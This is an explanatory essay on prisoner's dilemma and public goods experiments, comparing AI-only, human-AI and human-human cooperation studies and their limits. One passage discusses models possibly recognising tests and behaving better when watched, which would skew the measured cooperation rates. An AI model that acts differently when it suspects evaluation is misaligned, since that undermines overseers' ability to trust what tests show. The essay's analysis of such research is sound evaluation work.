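# Limits of AI-to-AI social dilemma experiments for predicting how people and AI cooperate

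## Social dilemma games and the three ways to pair players

A social dilemma is a situation in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. Researchers have studied social dilemmas since the 1950s by having people play simple games, usually for money. More recently, they have had AI agents play the same games, and many of these experiments have no human players. AI-only experiments measure how often agents cooperate with one another. They don't measure how AI cooperates with people, though readers often take the results as a forecast of that.

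A hypothetical developer builds an agent to settle refund disputes for an online shop. Before release, the developer runs a few thousand practice disputes between two copies of the agent, one acting for the shop and one for the customer. Either side can gain by misstating the facts (the customer exaggerates the damage, the shop denies a fault it knows about), but both do better if neither does than if both do. The two copies deal honestly almost every time. After release, a real customer replaces one of the copies. How often will the agent and the customer cooperate? Chatbots already do this kind of work. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) lists negotiation, financial advice and customer service among their jobs.

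### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model of the dispute is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. To explain the idea to an audience of psychologists, Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997).

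When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. Each player gets the reward, R, if both cooperate and the punishment, P, if both defect. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The table below uses T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, the values in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment with people and a chatbot. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

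| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Player defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does. It earns 37 instead of 30 if the partner cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But two players who both defect get 17 each when they could have had 30. Researchers often add a second condition, 2R > T + S. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) explains that without this condition, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. The game here meets the condition because 2R is 60 and T + S is 37, so players who took turns would average only 18.5 a round, compared with 30 for cooperating.

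### One round or many

That argument for defection holds when the players meet once, and it can also hold when they meet repeatedly. If both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds, the tenth is a one-shot game and both defect in it. Nothing they do in round nine can then change round ten, so both defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

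Experimenters avoid a known last round by ending the game at random. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability, δ, called the continuation probability. Dal Bó and Fréchette trace this method to a 1978 experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan. The expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so a game with δ = 0.8 lasts five rounds on average. Each complete series of rounds is called a supergame.

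Real dealings do have a limit, which could be an objection to the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper who cannot make more than one sale a second or live for a thousand years. He and his customer can be sure that they will make no more than a trillion transactions, so backward induction seems to apply again. The model avoids this by assuming that the chance of another round stays at δ however long the game has run. That seems a fair simplification for a customer who may or may not come back next month.

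Repetition can sustain cooperation because a player can answer a defection in later rounds. The harshest answer is a strategy with the name grim trigger: cooperate in the first round, keep cooperating until someone defects, then defect for ever. Suppose the partner follows it. A player who always cooperates earns R in round one, R in round two if there is one (probability δ), R in round three (probability δ²) and so on, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns T in the first round. From then on the partner defects, the best remaining move is to defect too, and the expected total is T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

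R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiply both sides by 1 − δ, collect the terms in δ, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 7/20 = 0.35.

With δ = 0.8, the cooperator expects 150 and the defector 105. With δ = 0.2, the cooperator expects 37.5 and the defector 41.25, so the threat of future punishment is too weak to deter defection.

Cooperation is possible above the threshold but not certain, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium (neither player can gain by changing strategy alone) at every value of δ. A player's best choice therefore depends on what the player expects of the partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a way to calculate how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile, assuming that the partner plays either grim trigger or permanent defection. At δ = 0.8, grim trigger earns 150 against grim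 trigger and 68 against permanent defection, while permanent defection earns 105 and 85. If q is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 150q + 68(1 − q) ≥ 105q + 85(1 − q), which simplifies to q ≥ 17/62, or about 27%. At δ = 0.5, still well above the 0.35 threshold, the required probability rises to about 74%. A customer and a copy of the shop's agent may hold quite different beliefs about the agent, and at δ = 0.5 a modest difference could determine whether they cooperate.

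### Public goods, trust and ultimatum games

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. In the version of Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, each of n players receives y tokens and decides how many of them, gᵢ, to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays a tokens to every player, including those who put in nothing. Player i's payoff is

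πᵢ = y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), with 0 < a < 1 < na.

Because a is below 1 and na is above 1, a player who contributes a token gets back less than one token, but the group as a whole gets back more than one. Fehr and Gächter use four players, 20 tokens each and a = 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others with 24. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20. Whatever the others do, a player ends with 12 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by contributing them.

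Experimenters vary these numbers. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, for example, Li and Shirado (2025) double the contributions of four players, share the total equally (a = 0.5), and let each player contribute only everything or nothing. Fehr and Gächter also have a version with a second stage, in which players see who contributed what and can pay to punish one another. Each punishment point takes a tenth of the target's income from the round, and the price to the punisher rises from 1 for one point to 30 for ten. A player who cared only about money would not pay to punish in a group that will never meet again, so paying there suggests that people will bear a cost to uphold a social norm, a shared expectation of how one ought to act.

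In two further games, players move in turn. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced one of them, the trust game. A first mover sends any part of a sum of money to an anonymous second mover, and the experimenter triples the amount sent before the second mover receives it. The second mover then chooses how much to send back. The first transfer measures trust, and the second measures reciprocity.

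In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both players get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a rejection shows a willingness to give up money rather than accept an unfair split.

### Five strategies

A strategy for a repeated game specifies a move for every possible history of play. Five simple strategies recur in the research. Two of them, always cooperate and always defect, ignore the partner's moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger is the unforgiving rule from the derivation above. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (37 or 30 in the example) and switches after a poor one (17 or 0). The table shows each strategy's move, cooperate (C) or defect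 (D), given what happened in the previous round.

| Strategy | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D, for good | D, for good | D, for good |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

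Suppose two players with the same strategy have been cooperating and one of them defects by mistake. Two grim-trigger players then defect for the rest of the game, earning 17 each per round. Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, because each copies the other's last move, and they average 18.5 each per round. With two win-stay lose-shift players, the one who slipped defects again after earning 37, and the other switches to defecting after earning 0. Both then earn 17, so both switch back to cooperating.

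Even in a game this simple, how well a strategy does with a copy of itself is a poor guide to how well it does with other players. Win-stay lose-shift does very well with its own copy, but against a player who always defects it returns to cooperation every second round, so it alternates between earning 0 and 17, an average of 8.5. Tit-for-tat against the same player earns 0 in the first round and 17 in every round after that.

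### Three kinds of agent

The term "AI agent" covers machines that choose their moves in very different ways. The oldest kind, the scripted bot, follows a rule that a programmer wrote in advance. One such rule, tit-for-tat, takes a line or two of code.

A reinforcement learner starts without such a rule. It tries moves, receives payoffs and adjusts its play to earn more. One common type, the Q-learner, estimates the long-run payoff of each move in each situation, updates the estimate after every round and mostly picks the move with the higher estimate. Those estimates depend on its training partners, so the same algorithm can learn different strategies when trained with different partners.

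Language-model agents are the newest kind and the one the developer in the refund case would most likely use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, processes its answers and keeps track of the state of the task. In a game, the harness supplies the rules and the history of play as text, the model writes a reply, and the harness extracts a move from it. The model doesn't have to be trained on the game, but it may already have learned about such games from scientific literature in its training text. Because of this concern, Li and Shirado did not tell their models in advance that a public goods game would repeat.

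Two language-model agents are copies if they use the same model in the same harness with the same instructions. Copies can still choose differently in the same situation because the model's output is partly random. A developer who rewrites the instructions has in effect made a new agent, whose play needs testing again.

### Who plays whom

With people and AI agents available, there are three ways to fill the two seats of a prisoner's dilemma.

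The first pairing is AI with AI. It includes self-play, in which an agent plays or trains against copies of itself, and can include cross-play, in which an agent meets partners it has not trained or been tested with. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the early 1980s had both, since every program played all the other entries and a copy of itself. Group games allow finer mixtures. Li and Shirado fill four seats with two language models in all five possible proportions, from four of one to four of the other.

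The second pairing, human with AI, is used in mixed experiments. It predates language models by decades, since people in Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment played against a programmed strategy. Most of what economists and psychologists know about cooperation comes from the third pairing, human with human.

Results from the three pairings are comparable only if they use the same measure. The cooperation rate is the share of decisions that are cooperative. The joint rate is the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, and it can be much lower. If the shop's agent cooperates in every round and the customer in 40% of them, the pair's cooperation rate is 70% and its joint rate is 40%. Two copies of a model that each cooperated in 70% of rounds would also have a cooperation rate of 70%, but neither would cooperate more often than the other.

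The developer has measured how AI cooperates with AI but needs to know how people cooperate with AI. Interpreting that result also requires a baseline of how people cooperate with each other. Suppose customers cooperate with the agent 60% of the time. They may be holding back because it is a machine, or refund disputes may make people less cooperative with anyone. If the same customers cooperate 75% of the time with a human clerk who plays exactly as the agent does, the difference of 15 percentage points is a machine penalty, the amount by which people cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the same game. If they cooperate 60% of the time with the clerk too, there is no penalty, and the developer should look for the problem in the game.

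## What experiments with only AI agents measure

A cooperation rate from an AI-only experiment measures how often one model cooperates under one prompt with particular partners. Changing any of these can move the rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero, so a developer who wants to use the rate first has to know which model, prompt and partners produced it.

### How an experiment runs

In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a typical case, the prompt first tells the model that it is taking part in a study and should read the instructions carefully. It then gives the rules of the game, in which each of four players starts with 100 points and picks Option A, which contributes all of them, or Option B, which keeps them. The prompt describes everything else as uncertain, including which strategies are preferable, how far to trust the other players and whether they will meet again, and it doesn't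 give the model a goal.

A one-shot game ends with the model's first choice. The experimenters only want to know which option the model picks, so they don't need three other players. They ask the same question 100 times, and the cooperation rate is the share of answers that are Option A.

A repeated game does need other players. After each round, the harness adds to the prompt how many of the others chose each option and how much the model earned. It then gives the model another 100 points and requests its next choice. If the model is the only player to contribute, its 100 points are doubled and it gets back a quarter, so it earns 50 points. Earlier rounds stay in the prompt, so each choice can depend on all of them.

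### GPT-4o against o1

Li and Shirado first tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It contributed in 96 of 100 one-shot public goods games. They then used chain-of-thought prompting, which made the model write out a set number of reasoning steps before answering. The cooperation rate fell by roughly 60% with five or six steps, and was 33% with fifteen. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut the rate by 57.7%.

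One of the five-step replies suggests how this can happen. The model clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, compared the two, and finished by allowing for uncertainty and maximising self-interest. The prompt contained no instruction to maximise the model's own points, so in this reply at least, the selfish goal came from the reasoning.

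The second experiment compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, is a reasoning model. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive double. In the notation of the payoff table, T = 300, R = 200, P = 100 and S = 0. The results table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated, according to Li and Shirado.

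| Models (ordinary, then reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash-Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, same with extended thinking | 100, 0 | 64, 0 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every family, but the families differed so much that testing only one would be misleading. Reasoning made little difference to Claude's cooperation, and DeepSeek's models rarely if ever cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, with or without reasoning. The effect of reasoning on punishment also varied by family. When another player took points from a third party, GPT-4o gave up points to punish the taker in 98 of 100 trials, while o1 did so in 59. The DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished the taker in all 100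 trials, slightly more often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

In the third experiment, groups of four played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average total of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals appear to count only what a group gained beyond the points it was given. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's wealth, so a group gains 4,000 if all four players contribute in every round. On that reading, the GPT-4o groups achieved about 98% of the possible gain and the o1 groups 18.5%.

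Groups with two GPT-4o and two o1 players cooperated less than all-GPT-4o groups and more than all-o1 groups. In these mixed groups, 57.5% of first-round choices were cooperative, and the rate later settled below 50%. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, while o1 contributed a little more. The o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players in their own group, at least in the early rounds, by free-riding on their contributions. GPT-4o's near-perfect cooperation with copies of itself therefore didn't carry over even to groups that included another language model.

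### From AI players to advice about people

Li and Shirado draw several conclusions about people. They warn in their introduction that people may take a reasoning model's suggestions as optimal even in a social dilemma. They add in their conclusion that relying on such outputs could erode the norms that support human cooperation. In their ethics section, they suggest that users might cite an AI's recommendation to justify not cooperating, and that uncooperative agents could weaken teams of people and AI. Shirado went further in PsyPost's *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior*, saying that greater intelligence in a reasoning model "does not mean that model can actually develop a better society".

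Most of these statements are hedged, and they may well be right, but the experiments don't test them. The models played for themselves and did not advise anyone. To get from the data to the warning, one has to assume that a model that keeps its own points would tell a person to do the same, that the person would listen, and that the person would otherwise have cooperated. The first assumption would be easy to check by asking the same models to advise a player, but testing the other two requires human participants.

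The published paper's limitations section doesn't mention the absence of human players. It lists the unexplained mechanism behind the results, the small set of standard games, the varying results on punishment, the use of English alone and the fixed order of the answer options. For anyone worried about human cooperation, the lack of human players matters more than the order of the options. The comparison with human psychology is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The title echoes that of a 2012 paper, "Spontaneous giving and calculated greed", which found more cooperation among people who decided quickly, but Li and Shirado describe the results of later human experiments on that question as mixed.

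### A different model or a different prompt?

Other experiments from the same year had partly similar results. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. Each round, the agents also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

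But more reasoning didn't always reduce contributions. OpenAI's o3-mini gave an average of 9.3 tokens on its lowest reasoning setting, 11.1 on the middle one and 12.6 on the highest. DeepSeek-V3, which had contributed in only 23 of Li and Shirado's 100 trials, gave 14.3 of its 20 tokens here. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in six games. The reasoning versions were on average no less cooperative than the others, and chain-of-thought prompting made no difference. Li and Shirado's finding looks solid for the models and prompts they used, but it doesn't apply to reasoning in general.

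The model's release year seems to matter even more. *Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) found that earlier models were unusually forgiving and slow to retaliate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-shot dilemmas, and the recent ones defected almost every time, including Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, still cooperated about half the time, though it contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

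Some of the apparent increase in selfishness between older and newer models could come from a change in instructions. GPT-4o appears in both experiments, and it contributed 96% of the time for Li and Shirado but about 20% of the time for Tewolde and colleagues. In both games, a contributed point returned half a point to the contributor. The groups had four players in one case and three in the other, a difference that seems too small to explain the gap. The prompts differed much more. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, and they had GPT-4o reason before choosing. In a one-shot dilemma, a player maximises its own points by defecting, so a model that defects under that instruction has shown that it understands the game and follows instructions. *CoopEval* doesn't test how recent models would play with no stated goal.

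Whether a prompt with a stated goal is more realistic than one without depends on the agent's job. A shop's refund agent, for example, will probably have instructions about whose money to protect, so an experiment that states a goal may be closer to its situation.

Even with selfish instructions, the recent models cooperated when the rules gave them a reason to. Tewolde and colleagues put payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The models mostly defected in the one-shot games, averaging 0.07. When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round, the average rose to 0.59. It reached 0.70 when players could hand their decision to a mediator that had announced in advance how it would choose, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that attached payments to particular moves. Changing partners every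 round while seeing the new partner's record raised the average much less, to 0.32, or to 0.23 with a fuller record.

### Longer memory and larger groups

The harness also determines how many earlier rounds a model can see. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied this number from 0 to 80. Two or three copies of the same model played one of four games, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round and a limit of 500 rounds. The prompts asked the agents to aim for long-term reward. By the reasoning of the previous section, cooperation should be easy to sustain when future rounds matter this much.

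Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92.1% of its prisoner's dilemma choices with two rounds visible and in 20.6% with 80. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to old defections. In their explanation, one defection draws a response, both remain in the prompt for dozens of rounds, and the model keeps finding reasons to retaliate. To check this, they kept the prompt at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the decline came from the content of the record rather than its length. Removing the written reasoning often raised cooperation too. In the game where this had the largest effect, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the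 time without reasoning and 6.9% with it.

This makes it hard to extrapolate from short experiments. Li and Shirado's groups played ten rounds, and a tester who stopped there would miss a decline that sets in when the model's context includes 20 or 40 rounds. The same agent could behave differently for a shop that stores every past dispute with a customer than for one that stores only the last two.

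In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the number of players instead. Asking a model for a move in every round takes too many calls with hundreds of agents, so they asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Each prompt asked for either a selfish or a collective attitude. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies in total, and the programs played 20-round games in groups of 4 to 256.

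The models responded differently to similar instructions. In the public goods game, groups running only Gemini's selfish strategies still did fairly well because those strategies often cooperated until the last round. Groups running only GPT's selfish strategies earned close to the minimum possible. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of higher-earning users. With groups of four, total earnings in the public goods game ended 65% of the way from the lowest possible to the highest. With groups of 64, that figure fell to 4%, and most users had switched to selfish prompts.

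Part of that drop comes from the rules of the game, which doubled contributions whatever the size of the group. A contributor got back half a token for each token contributed in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. A comparison that held this return constant might show a smaller effect. But large groups also did badly in two other games, including one in which a shared resource runs out if everybody takes too much. Willis and colleagues treat the results as signs of risk and of differences between models, not as precise predictions of what deployed agents will do.

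### What a cooperative choice may mean

Even when the aim is to learn only about AI agents, a cooperative choice in one of these games may not show a tendency to cooperate. The model may have made that choice because of the prompt's wording or material about the game in its training data, because it failed to find a strategy that earns more, or because it detected that it was being tested.

The goal stated in a prompt affects cooperation a great deal, while the exact phrasing seems to matter less. When Willis and colleagues replaced selfish prompts with collective ones in a four-player public goods game, the cooperation rate of Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies rose from 8% to 68%, averaged over all possible moves by the opponents. Synonyms such as "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial" generally produced similar strategies, and Kumar and colleagues found no effect from a second prompt template.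 Li and Shirado always made cooperation Option A and didn't check whether the order mattered. A model that tends to pick the first option would therefore look cooperative. This could have inflated some of the highest rates, but it can't explain why DeepSeek-V3 cooperated three times in 100 or why GPT-4o cooperated less often after reasoning.

The games are also famous, and a model may be repeating patterns from training text about them. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect the reason is its simplicity or its frequent appearance in training text. Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With 80 rounds visible, six of their seven models still cooperated in at least 85% of prisoner's dilemma choices, and most of them did much worse in at least one of the less famous games. But the games also differ in their payoffs and number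 of players, so neither experiment isolates the effect of training on text about them. A better test would keep the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma but present them in an unfamiliar story, such as the refund dispute.

Weak strategic ability was a more serious problem with older models than it is now. Cooperation that results from misreading the payoffs is weak evidence of how a more capable model will behave. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one move was always better but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". The newer models in *CoopEval* usually justified their choices by their own payoffs and by what the other players would rationally do, and they changed their play when contracts or mediators changed the incentives.

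In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated about equally whether the chance of another round (δ) was 70%, 80% or 90%. With Tewolde and colleagues' payoffs (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0), grim trigger can sustain cooperation from δ = 0.5 upwards, so cooperating in all three cases is reasonable. But under the previous section's calculation, cooperating requires about 43% confidence in the partner at δ = 0.7 and only 11% at δ = 0.9, so a player who was unsure of its partner should have reacted to the difference. When partners changed every round, the models cooperated more as the chance of another round fell, the opposite of what one would expect.

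The possibility that models recognise a test is the hardest to judge. Li and Shirado tell the model that it is in a study, and a choice between 100 points for oneself and 200 for someone else doesn't look like anything a customer would send. If a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, its measured cooperation rate would be too high. The rate could also be too low if the model treats the question as a game theory exam and gives the textbook answer. None of these experiments compares a game that looks like a test with one that looks like ordinary work, so the size and direction of the error are unknown.

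These problems matter less when an experiment changes one thing and measures the effect. Liu and colleagues, for example, gave models invented histories. Whatever made the models cooperate in the first place, a record full of defections made them cooperate less. Differences of this kind are more trustworthy than the absolute rates of cooperation.

### What the games do predict

Kumar and colleagues tested whether play in games predicts anything outside them. After their 41 models had played the six games, they put the same models in a simulated research project. Four teams of two or three agents took turns to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report, and all four teams shared one budget for computing costs. A separate model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. There were 17,388 runs.

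In the one game that stood out, players take tokens from a shared pool to improve their own work. A group's output is the quality of each member's work multiplied together, and the project succeeds only if both groups produce enough. A player can therefore ruin the group's output by taking too few tokens, or leave too few for everyone else by taking too many. Models that took more than average wrote worse reports. After controlling for model size and results on general ability tests, taking one standard deviation more was associated with scores 0.02 lower for accuracy, 0.16 lower for quality and 0.23 lower for completeness.

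Results from other games were mixed. Models that made more effort in a coordination game wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game, the standard laboratory measure of cooperation, wrote reports that scored higher on quality but lower on accuracy and completeness. A single cooperation score would have hidden these differences.

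The figures are also less certain than one might expect from 17,388 runs. Each model's game scores are the same in every run, which leaves only 41 cases for estimating the effects of six games and five other model characteristics. Kumar and colleagues therefore claim only an association. Two almost identical games about a shared resource, one with punishment and one without, had large estimated effects on quality in opposite directions, which often happens when two predictors overlap too much to separate their effects.

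Still, AI-only games are best suited to this kind of forecast, because the agents in the research teams were language models too. The games are also faster, with one run of all six taking a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single research project. If the shop's agent will settle disputes with other companies' AI agents, the developer could use games to screen candidate models and then check the best ones in realistic disputes between agents.

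## Why cooperation between two AI agents does not determine cooperation with a person

The developer's practice disputes produced a cooperation rate for two copies of the refund agent. Whether two players cooperate depends on both of them, so this rate describes the pair rather than the agent alone, and it may not hold when a customer replaces one of the copies.

### Three rates for one game

Write c(x, y) for the joint rate when x plays y. One agent and one population of people then have three rates between them.

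| | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| **AI player** | c(AI, AI) | c(human, AI) |
| **Human player** | c(human, AI) | c(human, human) |

The developer knows only c(AI, AI), but decades of experiments with people may provide a reasonable estimate of c(human, human). Do these two rates determine the rate of cooperation between an AI and a person?

They do if every player acts the same with every partner. Suppose the agent cooperates in a fixed share a of rounds and people in a fixed share h, whatever the other player does. Two copies of the agent then both cooperate in a² of rounds, two people in h², and a person and the agent in ah, which means that

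c(human, AI) = √(c(AI, AI) × c(human, human)).

Suppose an AI agent cooperates with probability a = 0.9 and a person with probability h = 0.7, whoever their partner is and independently of the partner's choice. The known rates of mutual cooperation are then 81% for two AI agents and 49% for two people, and the missing rate, for a person and an AI agent, is 63%. Even in this simple case, the AI-only rate isn't enough to predict the missing one. If a developer knows only the 81%, the missing rate could be anything from 0 to 90%, depending on h.

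The formula fails when players respond to their partners, as most do. For example, an agent that plays tit-for-tat always cooperates with its copy. In one town, half the people always defect and half play tit-for-tat. Two people who meet at random both play tit-for-tat a quarter of the time, so c(human, human) is 25%. In a second town, everyone tosses a coin each round to decide whether to cooperate, so c(human, human) is also 25%.

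In the first town, the agent and its partner both cooperate in every round for half the people and in no round for the rest, so the joint rate is 50%. In the second, both players cooperate in round one half the time. After that, they both cooperate only when the person's coin has come up "cooperate" twice in a row, which happens a quarter of the time, so the joint rate over five rounds is 30%. The same two known rates are therefore compatible with both 50% and 30%, even though nobody in either town treats a machine differently from a person. If people also cooperated less because their partner was a machine, the known rates would be even less useful for predicting the joint rate between a person and the agent.

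A low cooperation rate between two copies of an agent can also be misleading. One of the 13 scripted strategies in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) is suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Two such agents defect in every round, so their joint cooperation rate is 0%. If the same agent plays five rounds with a person who always cooperates, both cooperate in the last four, so the joint rate is 80%.

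These towns are invented, but Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, measured all three pairings in one game and found a similar result. Two players took turns picking from nine blocks until each had three. Players earned money for a matching set and lost money for a non-matching one. They could cooperate safely by accepting modest sets every round. They could earn more by alternating who got the valuable squares, but this required trusting the other player to give them up next time.

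When the ten human pairs couldn't communicate, they mostly cooperated in the safe way and never alternated. When a learning algorithm called S# was paired with itself, it often alternated and almost never played safe. Both kinds of pair had found a way to cooperate. But when twelve people played against a robot that ran S# and gave no signals, these mixed pairs cooperated in only about 25% of rounds, and both players often lost money.

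Whiting and colleagues tested whether the robot itself put people off. They had a confederate pick the blocks that S# chose, while ten participants believed they were playing an ordinary person. The results were similar to those with the robot. Fights were significantly more common than between two real people, though the drop in overall cooperation was only marginally significant in these small samples. The most likely cause is a mismatch between people's strategies and S#'s, which could not have appeared in the human pairs or the machine pairs.

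*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms and tested the best one, S++ (a version of S# without messages), with people in four games. S++ cooperated with its own copies, but it and a human partner reached the cooperative outcome in under 30% of rounds. People did not consistently cooperate with one another in these games either, which suggests that the algorithm was not solely responsible for the low rate. In a later study with messages, pairs of S# copies again did better than pairs that included a person. Crandall and colleagues attribute part of the difference to people often defecting after cooperation had been established and a sizable share of them breaking promises. S# seldom did either, which helped its copies keep cooperating with each other.

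### GPT-5.2 with human partners

The best recent evidence on a language-model agent comes from Anwar and Georgalos, whose payoffs appear in the first table of the opening section. Between March and June 2026, 234 participants in two university laboratories each played seven supergames, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Most played GPT-5.2, and the rest played another participant. Participants knew from the instructions which they were playing. GPT-5.2 began each supergame with no memory of the earlier ones. Participants were paid for one randomly drawn supergame and earned £14.89 on average, including a £5 show-up fee.

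The experiment had four treatments. In three of them, people played with GPT-5.2 and had either no chat, one chat before the first round of each supergame, or a chat before every round. In the fourth, people played with each other and could chat before every round.

| Partner and chat | Participants | Both cooperated | Participant cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 45.3% | 48.9% |
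| GPT-5.2, chat before first round | 72 | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 69.0% | 76.3% |

A single conversation accounts for almost the whole effect of chat. With chat before every round, the joint cooperation rate was 14.2 percentage points higher with GPT-5.2 than with a person, mainly because GPT-5.2 was a more cooperative partner. Participants' own cooperation was only 8.4 points higher with GPT-5.2, a statistically borderline result (p = 0.051), and that gap shrank to 3 points in the last three supergames.

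Reasoning models mostly free-rode in Li and Shirado's one-shot games. GPT-5.2 is a reasoning model, but it opened cooperatively in at least 89% of supergames in every treatment and round of the session, and usually in nearly all of them. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64.3% of supergames, and the person defected first in 99.6% of those breakdowns. With one conversation, cooperation broke down in 26.8% of supergames, and the person defected first in 81.5% of those cases. With a conversation before every round, the figures were 31.7% and 95.0%.

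Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which mix of six strategies best fits people's choices, allowing for occasional slips. When people played with a human partner and could chat before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, at 39.5%, while always cooperating accounted for 14.6%. With GPT-5.2 under the same rules, always cooperating was the most common strategy, at 40.1%, and the estimated share of tit-for-tat was zero. These estimates suggest that people tend to reciprocate with a human partner but are more likely to cooperate unconditionally with the AI.

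The fall in tit-for-tat is statistically significant, but the rise in unconditional cooperation isn't quite (p = 0.062). The two strategies are also hard to tell apart, because they produce identical choices until someone defects, and only 16.1% of rounds in that treatment came after a defection. It seems safe to say that people played differently with the two kinds of partner, but less safe to say that they would have let GPT-5.2 exploit them.

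According to the paper's abstract, participants keep their promises to cooperate but carry out only about half of their threats to punish. Cooperation followed 94% to 98% of offers to cooperate if the partner did, while punishment followed threats in 50% of the 108 cases where the partner had defected. But these figures combine people and GPT-5.2, which made nearly all the threats. With chat before every round, 64.1% of GPT-5.2's turns in the conversation contained a threat, compared with 1.6% of people's. People made about 14 of the 558 threats, so the great majority of the threats that weren't carried out were the AI's.

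Promises between people are a cleaner test. Participants cooperated 84.6% of the time after promising, compared with 81.0% after messages of any kind. A promise was a good sign of cooperation, but only slightly better than messages in general.

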